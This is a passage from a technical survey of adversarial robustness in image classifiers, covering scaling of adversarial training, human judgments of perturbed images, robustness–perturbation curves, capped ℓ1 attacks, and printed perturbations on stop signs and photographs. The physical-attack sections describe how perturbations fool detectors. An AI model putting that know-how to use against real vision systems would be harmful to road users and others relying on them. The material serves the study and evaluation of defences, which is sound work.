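In this range, making the network ten times larger adds 3.5 points, and using ten times as many images adds 5.7. Using images with an FID of 6.79 instead of 1.65 loses about as many points as removing nine-tenths of the images. The gain from adding images shrinks as the dataset grows, and going from 100 million images to a billion would add only 3.4 points.

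Part of the gain from more images comes from more computation. Each network in these runs processed nearly every image only once, so ten times as many images meant ten times as many training steps. Prach and Lampert held computation constant on much smaller datasets, and more images still helped.

Adversarial training is hard to scale up because, with ten attack steps per image, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. According to the fitted laws, as computation grows, the number of parameters and the number of images should increase at about the same rate if the images are good. With the worst images, more of the computation should go into a larger network.

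Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network on more images, using the same amount of computation as the previous record holder. Their network had 79 million parameters and reached a robust accuracy of 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network, which had 267 million parameters. The earlier network had evidently been too large for its training set.

Their best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct. It reached 73.71%, which still led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%, so real photographs aren't essential for training the classifier, although the generators need them.

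The predicted ceiling of about 90% is much less certain than the predictions for networks of ordinary size. The team estimates that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while its best network used a little over 10²¹. Another of the team's formulas fits the same kind of data well but gives a lowest possible loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would lower the ceiling to about 87%.

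Whether there is a ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. The simplest of the team's three methods fits a power law with no minimum loss. For one set of generated images, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the 0.56 that the main formula treats as the minimum for those images. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence of diminishing returns than of a limit.

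### Perturbations that change what people see

Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to correct, because the perturbation changes what the image shows. The best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of these images and then the clean ones. They were right on about 64% of the attacked images on average, and each did at least 21% worse than on the clean versions. GPT-4 was right on 44% of the attacked images.

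The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In about 39% of those, the perturbation had made the image look like a different class, and most raters made the same mistake as the network. In the others, no object was clearly visible. One horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to the raters after each pixel value changed by at most 8/255.

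The network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% when the invalid images, in which the attack has changed the visible object, are excluded. The standard benchmark counts a changed prediction on these images as a successful attack, although the network is arguably behaving correctly. A perfect score at this perturbation budget may therefore be the wrong target.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%, close to the main formula's ceiling. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because they assume that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right, and they used three raters, all from their own team. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people would presumably lower human accuracy further.

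In earlier work that the team reviews, perturbations computed on robust networks fool people more easily than those computed on ordinary ones. Perturbations from ordinary networks have mostly fooled people only when those people had very little time to look. Making a network more robust may therefore increase the share of successful attacks that also change what people see.

### Larger models since 2024

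The developers of the billion-parameter ImageNet network increased data, parameters and computation together, so its reported robust accuracy of 71.0% can't be credited to data alone. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* found that larger networks usually did better after adversarial training. Networks trained without it had poor robustness, and their size made little difference.

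More recently, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested the effect of spending extra computation when the model answers, using models that take both images and text. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the extra computation did little for a model whose vision component had received only light adversarial training. Its tests at smaller perturbation budgets suggest that light training can be enough for the extra computation to help. The extra computation seems to build on adversarial training rather than replace it.

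### Thirty-six models without gradient attacks

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of training set sizes. The researchers, at ETH Zurich, tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They randomly changed colours and brightness, overlaid two kinds of geometric mask on the images, and moved objects onto new backgrounds. They also used standard datasets of corrupted images (with noise, blur and simulated weather) and artistic renditions (such as sketches and embroidery).

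None of these changes were made using a model's gradients or limited in size. Because they weren't chosen to make a particular model err, resistance to them, like resistance to random noise, is weak evidence of resistance to PGD.

Across the 36 models, the attack success rate was on average 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters. The rate was calculated over the images each model classified correctly before the change. The artistic renditions have no clean originals, so the team had to approximate the denominator for them.

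Those two figures come from separate fits, and the larger models tended to have larger training sets. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data accounted for only 0.46 points and a tenfold increase in model size for 12.5. Differences in data quality may have hidden some of the benefit of more data. The team also ran separate fits for models trained on images scraped from the web and for the rest. In both groups, a tenfold increase in data lowered the attack success rate by about 4.4 points, but at any given dataset size, the rate was about 7 points higher for the web-trained models. These two fits ignore model size, so they may overstate the effect of data.

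Comparisons within one family of models offer better control:

| Model | Training images | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14, MetaCLIP | 400 million | 27.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L-14, MetaCLIP | 2.5 billion | 24.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L-14, DFN | 2 billion | 24.0% |
| CLIP EVA02-L-14 | 2 billion | 18.5% |
| BEiTv2, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 1.2 million | 25.4% |
| BEiTv2, fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 14 million | 20.1% |

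The two MetaCLIP models share an architecture and image selection method, and training on six times as many images lowered the attack success rate by 2.8 points. Additional data lowered the rate for BEiTv2 by 5.3 points, though the reduction varied widely between attacks. The rate fell from 61.1% to 23.9% for objects on one kind of noisy background but barely moved for random colour changes.

The DFN and EVA02 models had equally large training sets but differed by 5.5 points. The team attributes this to how the models' developers selected the images. EVA02 also has a modified architecture and a different starting point, so image selection may not explain the whole gap. The DFN model did worst of the four CLIP models under the heaviest circular mask, with a success rate of 87.7%. Its quality filter may have removed photographs of partly hidden objects, which would have made the training data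 worse for this test even if it improved the data for other purposes.

The largest DINOv2 model, which learned without labels from 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest average, 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but didn't beat it. Six volunteers did better than the models on the masked images, identifying over 93% of objects even under the heaviest version of the most difficult mask. People can evidently recognise an object through a large visible mask, though an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can sometimes prevent them from recognising it.

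Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient attacks to future work. AutoAttack results on models pre-trained with ImageNet-21k suggest that, for ordinary networks, the trend would not carry over to these attacks.

### What networks accept as a cat

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* offers a geometric explanation for why these networks remain vulnerable. It examines all the inputs that a network assigns to one class with a probability above 0.9, including inputs that look nothing like photographs. To sample this region, the researchers start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability of the chosen class, such as "cat", passes that threshold.

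They then measure in how many directions the samples vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. The table compares each network's region with photographs of the same class:

| Network | Values per image | Dimensions of the network's region | Dimensions of photographs |
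|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A region's volume typically grows exponentially with its dimension, so these networks confidently classify vastly more images as cats than people would. The researchers call this "exponential misalignment". A region that extends in almost every direction is also likely to pass close to any given photograph of a dog, so that an attacker needs to change the photograph only slightly.

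CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, yet its region for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as its region for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise. Adversarial training did reduce the number of dimensions. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions, and the same trend appeared on ImageNet. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the deer region had 80 dimensions and the dog region had 133, and some of the network's samples were recognisable animals. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43%, the frog region had 3,016 dimensions.

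The correlation fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that reducing the dimensions makes attacks fail. The 18 networks also differed in architecture, training data and computation, and nobody had trained any of them specifically to have smaller regions.

The high thresholds make the comparison harder to interpret. When robust networks classify a test image correctly, they usually give that class a probability of only 60–70%, so few photographs would fall in the regions the researchers measured. For CLIP, the researchers required an image-text similarity score of 0.6, while real photographs score about 0.3 with a simple description.

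An attacker doesn't need to reach these regions either. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a squared ℓ2 distance of 3, whereas the squared distance to the smallest regions was about 600 from random noise and only slightly less from photographs. AutoAttack still changes the predictions of the most robust networks on about a fifth of the test images, because it only has to make some wrong class score higher than the right one, even if the network isn't confident in that wrong class.

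Even the most robust networks have regions with about 25 times as many dimensions as photographs, and the directions in which these regions vary match those of photographs little better than chance. The researchers conclude that robustness will require networks whose regions are as small as people's, but they don't offer a method for training them. Building such a network and running strong attacks on it would directly test their explanation.

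## Experiments that vary the perturbation budget

A robust accuracy of 60% at ε = 8/255 leaves open whether the figure would be 40% or 4% at twice that budget. A robustness–perturbation curve gives the robust accuracy at every ε. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier label image x wrongly, or zero if it already does. The curve is then

ρ(ε) = share of test images with d(x) > ε

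Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy when the perturbation budget is zero, because the attacker can't change the input. It can't rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does.

### Tracing the curve in one run

Tracing a curve with PGD or AutoAttack takes a separate run for each budget ε. A minimum-norm attack returns the size of the smallest successful perturbation it finds, so a single run on each image gives the whole curve.

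Scionis and colleagues adapted Auto-PGD for this purpose. Their version keeps a separate size limit for each image and sets it initially by estimating the distance to the decision boundary as if the network were linear. This estimate is exact for the earlier linear classifier, whose score of 0.5 falls by 10ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.05, but it is only a first guess for a deep network. After each step, the attack shrinks the limit toward the smallest successful perturbation so far if the prediction is wrong, and expands it otherwise.

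Each distance found this way is an upper bound on the true minimum, because the search may have missed a smaller successful perturbation. If a perturbation of size 9/255 succeeds, the true minimum is at most 9/255. The measured curve therefore lies on or above the true curve at every ε.

Suppose two minimum-norm attacks, A and B, find these ℓ∞ distances for five images, in units of 1/255:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
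|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (already misclassified) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | 16 |

To get the curve, we count the distances greater than each ε:

| ε | Attack A | Attack B | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 4/255 | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| 8/255 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 12/255 | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 16/255 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

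Attack B looks stronger at 8/255 and attack A at 12/255. An attacker who can run both gets the lower curve throughout.

### The attack frontier

Scionis and colleagues call the curve from the smallest distances that any attack in a pool has found the attack frontier. To score a single attack against it, they compare areas under the curves. The area under a complete curve equals the average distance, which is 7.2/255 for the frontier in the example. The score is the Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

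AOI = (ρ(0) · ε_min − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − area under the frontier)

Here ε_min is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and both areas are measured up to that budget. In the example, ε_min is 16/255 and ρ(0) is 0.8, so the first term is 12.8/255. The areas are 7.8/255 for attack A and 8.2/255 for attack B, so attack A scores 5.0/5.6, or 89%, and attack B scores 4.6/5.6, or 82%.

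These scores depend on which attacks are in the pool, so a score of 100% means only that no attack in the pool did better. Suppose someone adds a third attack, which finds a perturbation of size 10/255 for image 5 and nothing better for the other images. The frontier now reaches zero at 11/255, and attack A's score falls from 89% to 71% even though its own results are the same.

The study's pool had seven minimum-norm methods, along with random restarts and runs toward particular wrong classes. Running the whole pool on every new network would take too much computation, so the team built smaller sets of attacks. Starting from an empty set, they repeatedly added the attack or extension of an attack that raised the average AOI most per query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network, so a gradient step takes two. They chose the sets using 17 networks and tested them on 13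 held-out ones, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. Average scores on the held-out networks were within 0.4 percentage points of those on the original 17.

The table compares the largest sets, which use 12,000 queries per image, with AutoAttack on the held-out networks. AutoAttack's queries are for the standard budget only.

| Norm | AOI at least as high as AutoAttack's | Robust accuracy at the standard ε no higher than AutoAttack's | Mean difference in robust accuracy | AutoAttack's queries per image |
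|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower | 219–3,682 |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower | 372–7,006 |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher | 192–6,691 |

AutoAttack needs fewer queries on weak networks because its later attacks have fewer images left to try. On ten of the held-out networks, it needed more than 4,000 queries per image in ℓ∞. The minimum-norm set, limited to 4,000 queries, came within 0.6 points of AutoAttack's robust accuracy on all ten. But on one ImageNet network, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 32.2% with 3,244 queries, while the minimum-norm set had reduced it only to 33.1% after 12,000.

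The minimum-norm sets have a clearer advantage in ℓ2. On another ImageNet network at ε = 3, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the largest set left 15.5%. AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 4.8% of the images.

The AOI comparison is less certain in ℓ∞. AutoAttack gives no distances, so the team ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls steeply and then flattens, a straight line lies above it and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Many of the ℓ∞ differences are tiny, such as 99.75% against 99.62%, so a small interpolation error could reverse them.

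The pool also contains only white-box attacks that follow gradients. If a defence masks its gradients, these attacks may all fail together, and the frontier will then be far too high even though every attack scores well relative to the frontier. AutoAttack has some protection against this because it includes the gradient-free Square Attack.

Scionis and colleagues suggest using the upper bounds to save computation. If a new network's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, further queries can only lower the new one, so a developer can reject it early. This works as long as the established network's curve is close to its true one. Otherwise, a stronger attack on that network could reverse the comparison.

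### Rankings that change with ε

The team also ranked 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet networks by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. In ℓ2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking as ε changed. In ℓ∞, all 10 ImageNet networks moved at least two places.

Some of this movement is unsurprising. At very small budgets, the order mostly follows clean accuracy. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, 11 scored between 62% and 72% at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so a difference of a few points can move a network several places. Most of the 20 were also trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and their ℓ2 curves may fall at a different rate from those of networks trained for ℓ2.

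Other changes in ranking are too large to dismiss. At ε = 0.5 in ℓ2, a network by Wang and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 71.1%, compared with 58.9% for one that Maini and colleagues trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together. At larger budgets, the second network had the higher robust accuracy.

To rank networks without choosing one ε, Scionis and colleagues introduced the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). They take the largest distance that any network in the comparison achieves for each image, and call the resulting curve the defence frontier. A network's DOI is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this frontier. Since both areas are average distances, we can calculate the index directly. Suppose two networks, P and Q, have these distances in units of 1/255:

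| Image | Network P | Network Q | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 | 16 | 9 | 16 |
| Average | 7.2 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| DOI | 84% | 79% | |

Network Q's robust accuracy equals or exceeds network P's at every budget below 9/255, and at 8/255 it is 60% compared with 40%. Network P still has the higher DOI because its predictions on two images withstand much larger perturbations.

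The real networks showed a similar pattern. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a network by Gowal and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 66.7%, just behind two others at 67.9% and 67.8%, but its DOI was the highest in the comparison, at 87.7% against their 83.8% and 83.7%.

The index doesn't require choosing a single budget, but it still depends on the range chosen. It gives every unit of ε the same weight, up to the budget at which every network misclassifies every image. Bartoldson and colleagues found that an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can already alter what people see in a CIFAR-10 image, so some of the area comes from budgets at which a changed prediction may be reasonable. For a known threat, the part of the curve near the attacker's likely budget is more informative than the index.

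Changing the norm can affect the rankings more than changing ε. The Gowal network came first of 20 in ℓ∞, but 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. At the standard ℓ1 budget of 12, its robust accuracy was 7.8%. A network that Jiang and colleagues trained against ℓ1 perturbations had 51.7% robust accuracy at that budget, but 35.7% at 8/255 in ℓ∞.

### Success rates on an adversarially trained network

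In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially against PGD at 8/255, then attacked it at six ℓ∞ budgets. Each attack took 500 gradient steps per image, which Auto-PGD divided among ten restarts. Their own attack, also called SDM, first lowers the probability of the correct class, then those of the competing wrong classes one at a time, so that a single wrong class can overtake the correct one. The table gives the attack success rates.

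| ε | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Auto-PGD | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 31.53% | 32.59% | 31.81% | 33.21% |
| 8/255 | 56.55% | 56.28% | 57.28% | 58.79% |
| 12/255 | 78.79% | 77.33% | 79.79% | 80.16% |
| 16/255 | 92.12% | 90.89% | 92.93% | 92.63% |
| 20/255 | 97.78% | 97.14% | 98.27% | 97.92% |
| 24/255 | 99.43% | 99.25% | 99.60% | 99.46% |

These rates appear to include images that the network misclassified before the attack, since the same paper lists "success rates" of 21–49% on ImageNet networks with no attack. If so, robust accuracy is 100% minus each rate, and under PGD it falls from 68% at 4/255 to 43% at the training budget and 8% at twice that budget.

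The choice of attack matters most in the middle of the curve. SDM is 2.24 points ahead of PGD at 8/255 but only 0.03 points ahead at 24/255, where nearly every image has an adversarial example that any of the attacks can find. The ranking of the attacks also changes with ε. Auto-PGD is ahead from 16/255 upward in Liu and colleagues' results, although they claim that SDM did best at every budget.

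In ℓ2, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which the team had modified to stay within a fixed budget, stopped improving:

| ε in ℓ2 | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36.51% | 37.94% |
| 1.0 | 71.12% | 70.26% |
| 1.5 | 92.24% | 89.11% |
| 2.0 | 98.70% | 94.27% |
| 2.5 | 99.87% | 94.73% |
| 3.0 | 99.99% | 94.74% |

Someone who had run only the Carlini–Wagner attack might have concluded that about 5% of the images were robust even to large perturbations. PGD shows that almost all of them have adversarial examples within the budget. The curve levelled off because the search failed, and a second attack was enough to reveal it. (An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, so researchers also use very large budgets to diagnose faulty attacks.)

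### When success hardly changes with ε

In the medical-imaging experiments of Curl and colleagues, success rates were almost constant over a sixteenfold range of budgets, from 2/255 to 32/255:

| Networks | White-box attacks | Transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 93.1–94.1% | 75.5–79.0% |
| Vision transformers | 99.5–100.0% | 91.4–92.8% |

Curl and colleagues conclude that attack success is "decoupled" from perturbation size and that the two capture different dimensions of adversarial behaviour, but this can't be true across all budgets. At ε = 0 an attack changes no predictions, so if perturbations caused these errors, success must have risen somewhere between zero and the smallest budget tested.

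Success may have reached its maximum at a budget below 2/255. That is plausible for networks with no adversarial training, and it would explain the contrast with the network of Liu and colleagues, where success rose from about a third to nearly 100%. If so, measurements at smaller budgets would show the rise.

The ceiling may also come mostly from errors that the networks made before any attack, which Curl and colleagues count as successes. Counting these errors both raises and flattens the curve. If an attack on the earlier network that guesses among nine tissue types changed 40% of its correct predictions at the smallest budget and 50% at the largest, the reported success rate would rise only from 93.3% to 94.4%.

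Neither explanation accounts for the 6–7% of white-box attacks on convolutional networks that failed. The success rate barely rises between budgets of 2/255 and 32/255, which suggests that the attacks missed adversarial examples that existed. If the images had none at 2/255, we would expect some to have one at 32/255. Across all the networks, FGSM succeeded in 91.5% of white-box attempts, while each of the five iterative attacks that used a single network's gradient succeeded in at least 97.7%, so FGSM missed adversarial examples in at least 6% of cases.

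The failures were also concentrated in one dataset. White-box attacks on convolutional networks succeeded 79.6% of the time on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The overall average was 93–94%, so the success rate on the other three datasets must have been about 98%. A CheXpert X-ray can have several correct labels, which makes it unclear when a prediction counts as wrong. Some of these failures may therefore come from the scoring rather than the search for a perturbation.

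Saturation, whether from strong attacks or from initial errors, therefore best explains the flat curves, and missed examples probably explain some of the remaining failures. The experiment is not good evidence that the size of a perturbation doesn't affect whether it succeeds.

### A cap on the change per pixel

An ℓ1 budget limits the total change but not how the attacker distributes it. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 4 is enough to turn four colour values from 0 to 1, or to change about 64 values by 16/255 each. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, added a second budget, c, for the largest change to any single value:

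‖δ‖₁ ≤ B and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c

When the per-pixel cap c is 1, the attack is the ordinary ℓ1 attack, because pixel values can't change by more than 1 anyway. Smaller caps make the attacker spread the change over more pixels.

Bringing the earlier linear classifier's score to zero takes a total change of 5, which an attacker can spread over the 100 inputs by changing each by 0.05. The per-input cap therefore has no effect unless it is below 0.05, in which case the attack fails however large the ℓ1 budget is. If one input carried all the weight, the attacker would have to make the whole change there, and a much looser cap could stop the attack.

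The attack has to account for the cap during its search. Suppose a gradient step produces changes of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 to three values, with B = 1 and c = 0.4. The usual ℓ1 projection subtracts the same amount from each change until the total is 1, which gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Clipping these to the cap leaves 0.4, 0.3 and 0, so 0.3 of the budget goes unused. Projecting onto both limits at once gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which uses the whole budget.

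On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255, Auto-PGD succeeded on 47% of the images when Shirian and colleagues clipped its finished perturbations, and on about 92% when it searched within both limits. A minimum-norm attack succeeded on 4% and about 92%, respectively. A researcher who only clips the perturbations afterwards could conclude that a network is robust when the attack failed because clipping removed part of its budget.

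The team tested six caps, from 64/255 down to 2/255, and looked for the smallest cap at which each attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate. The table gives some results for Auto-PGD, measured on images the network classified correctly before the attack. The ℓ1 budget was 4 for the CIFAR datasets and 20 for ImageNet.

| Test set and network | Success without a cap | Tightest cap | Success with that cap |
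|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.04% | 16/255 | 92.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 97.38% | 2/255 | 98.26% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 89.03% | 4/255 | 84.99% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 63.50% | 4/255 | 67.25% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 | 8.65% | 32/255 | 8.35% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 12.14% | 64/255 | 11.96% |
| ImageNet, trained against ℓ∞ | 20.79% | none | – |

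Across three attacks and six networks with ordinary training, a cap of 32/255 or tighter always met the 95% criterion. This was not simply because the attacks made smaller changes overall. With the same total change on each image, the uncapped Auto-PGD attack's typical largest change on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 was 0.31, compared with 0.06 under the cap. ℓ1 attacks on ordinarily trained networks therefore tend to make large changes to a few values but can usually succeed without them.

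In two rows of the table, success is higher with the cap than without it. The uncapped search must have missed adversarial examples in these cases, because every capped perturbation is also within the ordinary ℓ1 budget. On ViT-B/16, success was 63.50% without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255, so the uncapped attack missed adversarial examples for at least 15% of the images. A weak uncapped attack can make a cap seem to reduce success less than it does. Measured against 78.75% instead of 63.50%, the 4/255 cap keeps only 85% of the success and no longer meets the criterion.

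Additional runs reduced a similar gap on ResNet-50. A single run of Auto-PGD on 700 images succeeded on 88.71% without a cap and 92.71% with a cap of 64/255. After five runs, the rates were 92.43% and 94.43%.

On the network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, however, every cap reduced Auto-PGD's success below the 95% criterion. This makes sense because that training had made the network more robust to small changes spread over the whole image, so the ℓ1 attack depended more on large changes to a few values. Another attack, SLIDE, kept all of its success on the same network at a cap of 4/255. But SLIDE had succeeded on only 6.02% of the images without a cap, less than a third of Auto-PGD's rate, so its result is poor evidence that the cap makes no difference.

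## Trials with printed objects, viewing angles and distances

In the budget experiments, the classifier received the altered pixel values directly. When an attacker sticks a printed pattern on a road sign, the printer, the light, the camera and the camera's position all change the values before they reach the classifier, and any of these changes can remove the perturbation's effect.

### How a change of view weakens a pattern

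A camera records an object in fewer pixels the farther away it is. For a simple camera, the number of pixels across an object of width w at distance z is

pixels = f · w / z

where f is the focal length measured in pixels. With f = 1,000, a sign 0.6 m wide spans 60 pixels at 10 m and 20 pixels at 30 m.

Suppose the attacker computed a pattern of 224 × 224 pixels for that sign. Each camera pixel records roughly the average of the pattern pixels it covers. If the pattern raises or lowers every pixel by 8/255, with no relation between neighbours, most of the changes cancel in the average:

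| Distance | Width of the sign in the photograph | Pattern pixels per camera pixel | Typical remaining change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 200 pixels | 1.3 | 7.1/255 |
| 10 m | 60 pixels | 14 | 2.1/255 |
| 30 m | 20 pixels | 125 | 0.7/255 |

At 30 m, the typical change is less than one brightness step of an 8-bit image, and enlarging the photograph to the classifier's input size doesn't restore the detail. A coarse pattern survives much better. For example, uniform blocks a quarter of the sign's width are still 5 camera pixels wide at 30 m, and the pixels inside each block keep the full change.

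Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that resizing an image in software mixes colours in the same way, so a pattern can lose detail even without a camera.

When the camera views the sign at an angle θ from head-on, the sign's apparent width is multiplied by cos θ, while its height stays about the same. At 10 m and 60°, the sign is 30 pixels wide and 60 pixels tall, and at 75° it is only 16 pixels wide. Each camera pixel therefore averages more pattern pixels horizontally than vertically, and the pattern's shapes no longer have the proportions that the attacker chose.

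Colour changes too. Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen, lighting alters brightness and contrast, and the camera adds noise.

### Destruction rates for printed photographs

To measure these losses, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate. They took the images that the classifier labelled correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack, and counted how many it labelled correctly again after a transformation such as printing and photographing:

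destruction rate = (attacked images that become correct again) / (images that the attack flipped)

If an attack flips 50 images and the classifier gets 20 of them right from photographs of the printouts, the destruction rate is 40%.

The team printed 102 randomly chosen ImageNet images for each attack and budget and photographed them with a phone. These are the destruction rates, with ε on the 0–255 scale:

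| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely class | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

FGSM perturbations survived printing and photographing best, although the iterative attacks were generally stronger on the digital files. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks find subtler perturbations, which the printer and camera destroy more easily.

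A second test supports this. The team picked images for which the classifier was at least 80% confident in its correct label before the attack and in its wrong label afterwards. These confident errors did not always survive printing better than errors on random images. At ε = 16, the destruction rate was lower for FGSM, at 5.1%, but for the basic iterative method it was 60.0%, compared with 40.4% for random images. The basic iterative method's rate was also higher at the three smaller budgets.

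The destruction rate doesn't account for errors that photographing alone causes. In the confident group at ε = 2, the classifier correctly labelled 93.1% of the photographs of images attacked with the least likely class as the target, and 92.2% of the photographs of clean images. The perturbation no longer had a measurable effect, but the destruction rate was still below 100% because the classifier gets some clean photographs wrong. With FGSM at ε = 16, accuracy was 5.1% on the attacked photographs and 81.8% on the clean ones, so the perturbation caused most of the errors.

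Kurakin and colleagues also applied digital transformations to 1,000 images at ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples, and fewer than 20% of those aimed at the least likely class. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the examples from iterative attacks. This fits the averaging explanation, because blurring removes the differences between neighbouring pixels that a brightness change preserves.

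The printing test was fairly favorable to the attacker. The team pointed the camera almost straight at the page. Software then used QR codes printed in the corners, which a camera in a moving car would not have, to straighten each photograph and crop every image to its original shape.

### Stop signs at two distances

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, asked whether a perturbed stop sign would still fool an object detector as a car approached the sign. Their main target was YOLO. A classifier labels a whole image, while a detector also finds each object and draws a box around it.

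The trial used three attacks: FGSM with a very large budget of 51 on the 0–255 scale, an iterative version with 20 steps, and L-BFGS, an optimiser that penalises large changes instead of setting a limit. The attacks perturbed 100 signs against YOLO and 30 others against a traffic-sign classifier. The clean and perturbed signs were then printed on A4 paper and photographed from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. YOLO was run on all the photographs, including those of signs perturbed against the classifier, so the results for those signs also depend on whether the attack transfers from the classifier to YOLO.

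| Perturbed against | Attack | Signs found, 0.5 m | Signs found, 1.5 m | Destruction rate, 0.5 m | Destruction rate, 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | None | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Detector | FGSM | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Detector | Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| Detector | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier | None | 67% | 30% | – | – |
| Classifier | FGSM | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
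| Classifier | Iterative | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

For the iterative attack on the YOLO detector, the destruction rate rose from 32% to 86% as the camera moved back. But YOLO detected about as many perturbed signs at 1.5 m as at 0.5 m. The gap between its detection rates for perturbed and unperturbed signs closed because it detected far fewer unperturbed signs, 28% at 1.5 m compared with 65% at 0.5 m.

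The destruction rates appear to count only signs that YOLO could detect unperturbed at the same distance. The percentages match counts of 21 out of 65 signs at 0.5 m and 24 out of 28 at 1.5 m. At 1.5 m, then, the perturbation lost its effect on most of the signs that YOLO could still detect. But those 28 were presumably the easiest to detect, and a car relying on this detector would have missed over 70% of the signs at that distance whether or not someone had tampered with them.

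For FGSM against the classifier, the destruction rate instead fell with distance, from 70% to 22%. Lu and colleagues observed that perturbations computed on the classifier were coarser, which would make them more effective from farther away. This explanation is plausible, but the other two attacks on the classifier didn't show the same drop. The percentages match 14 out of 20 signs and 2 out of 9, and with only 9 signs, the true rate at 1.5 m could be anywhere from about 3% to 60%.

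The team also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove toward it several times, recording two frames per second. YOLO rarely misclassified the perturbed signs. In one run, it labelled a sign "sports ball" in two frames and classified it correctly in the others. In a separate laboratory test, a perturbed stop sign on a poster about 20 cm from the camera was consistently classified as a toilet from one angle, but correctly from the others.

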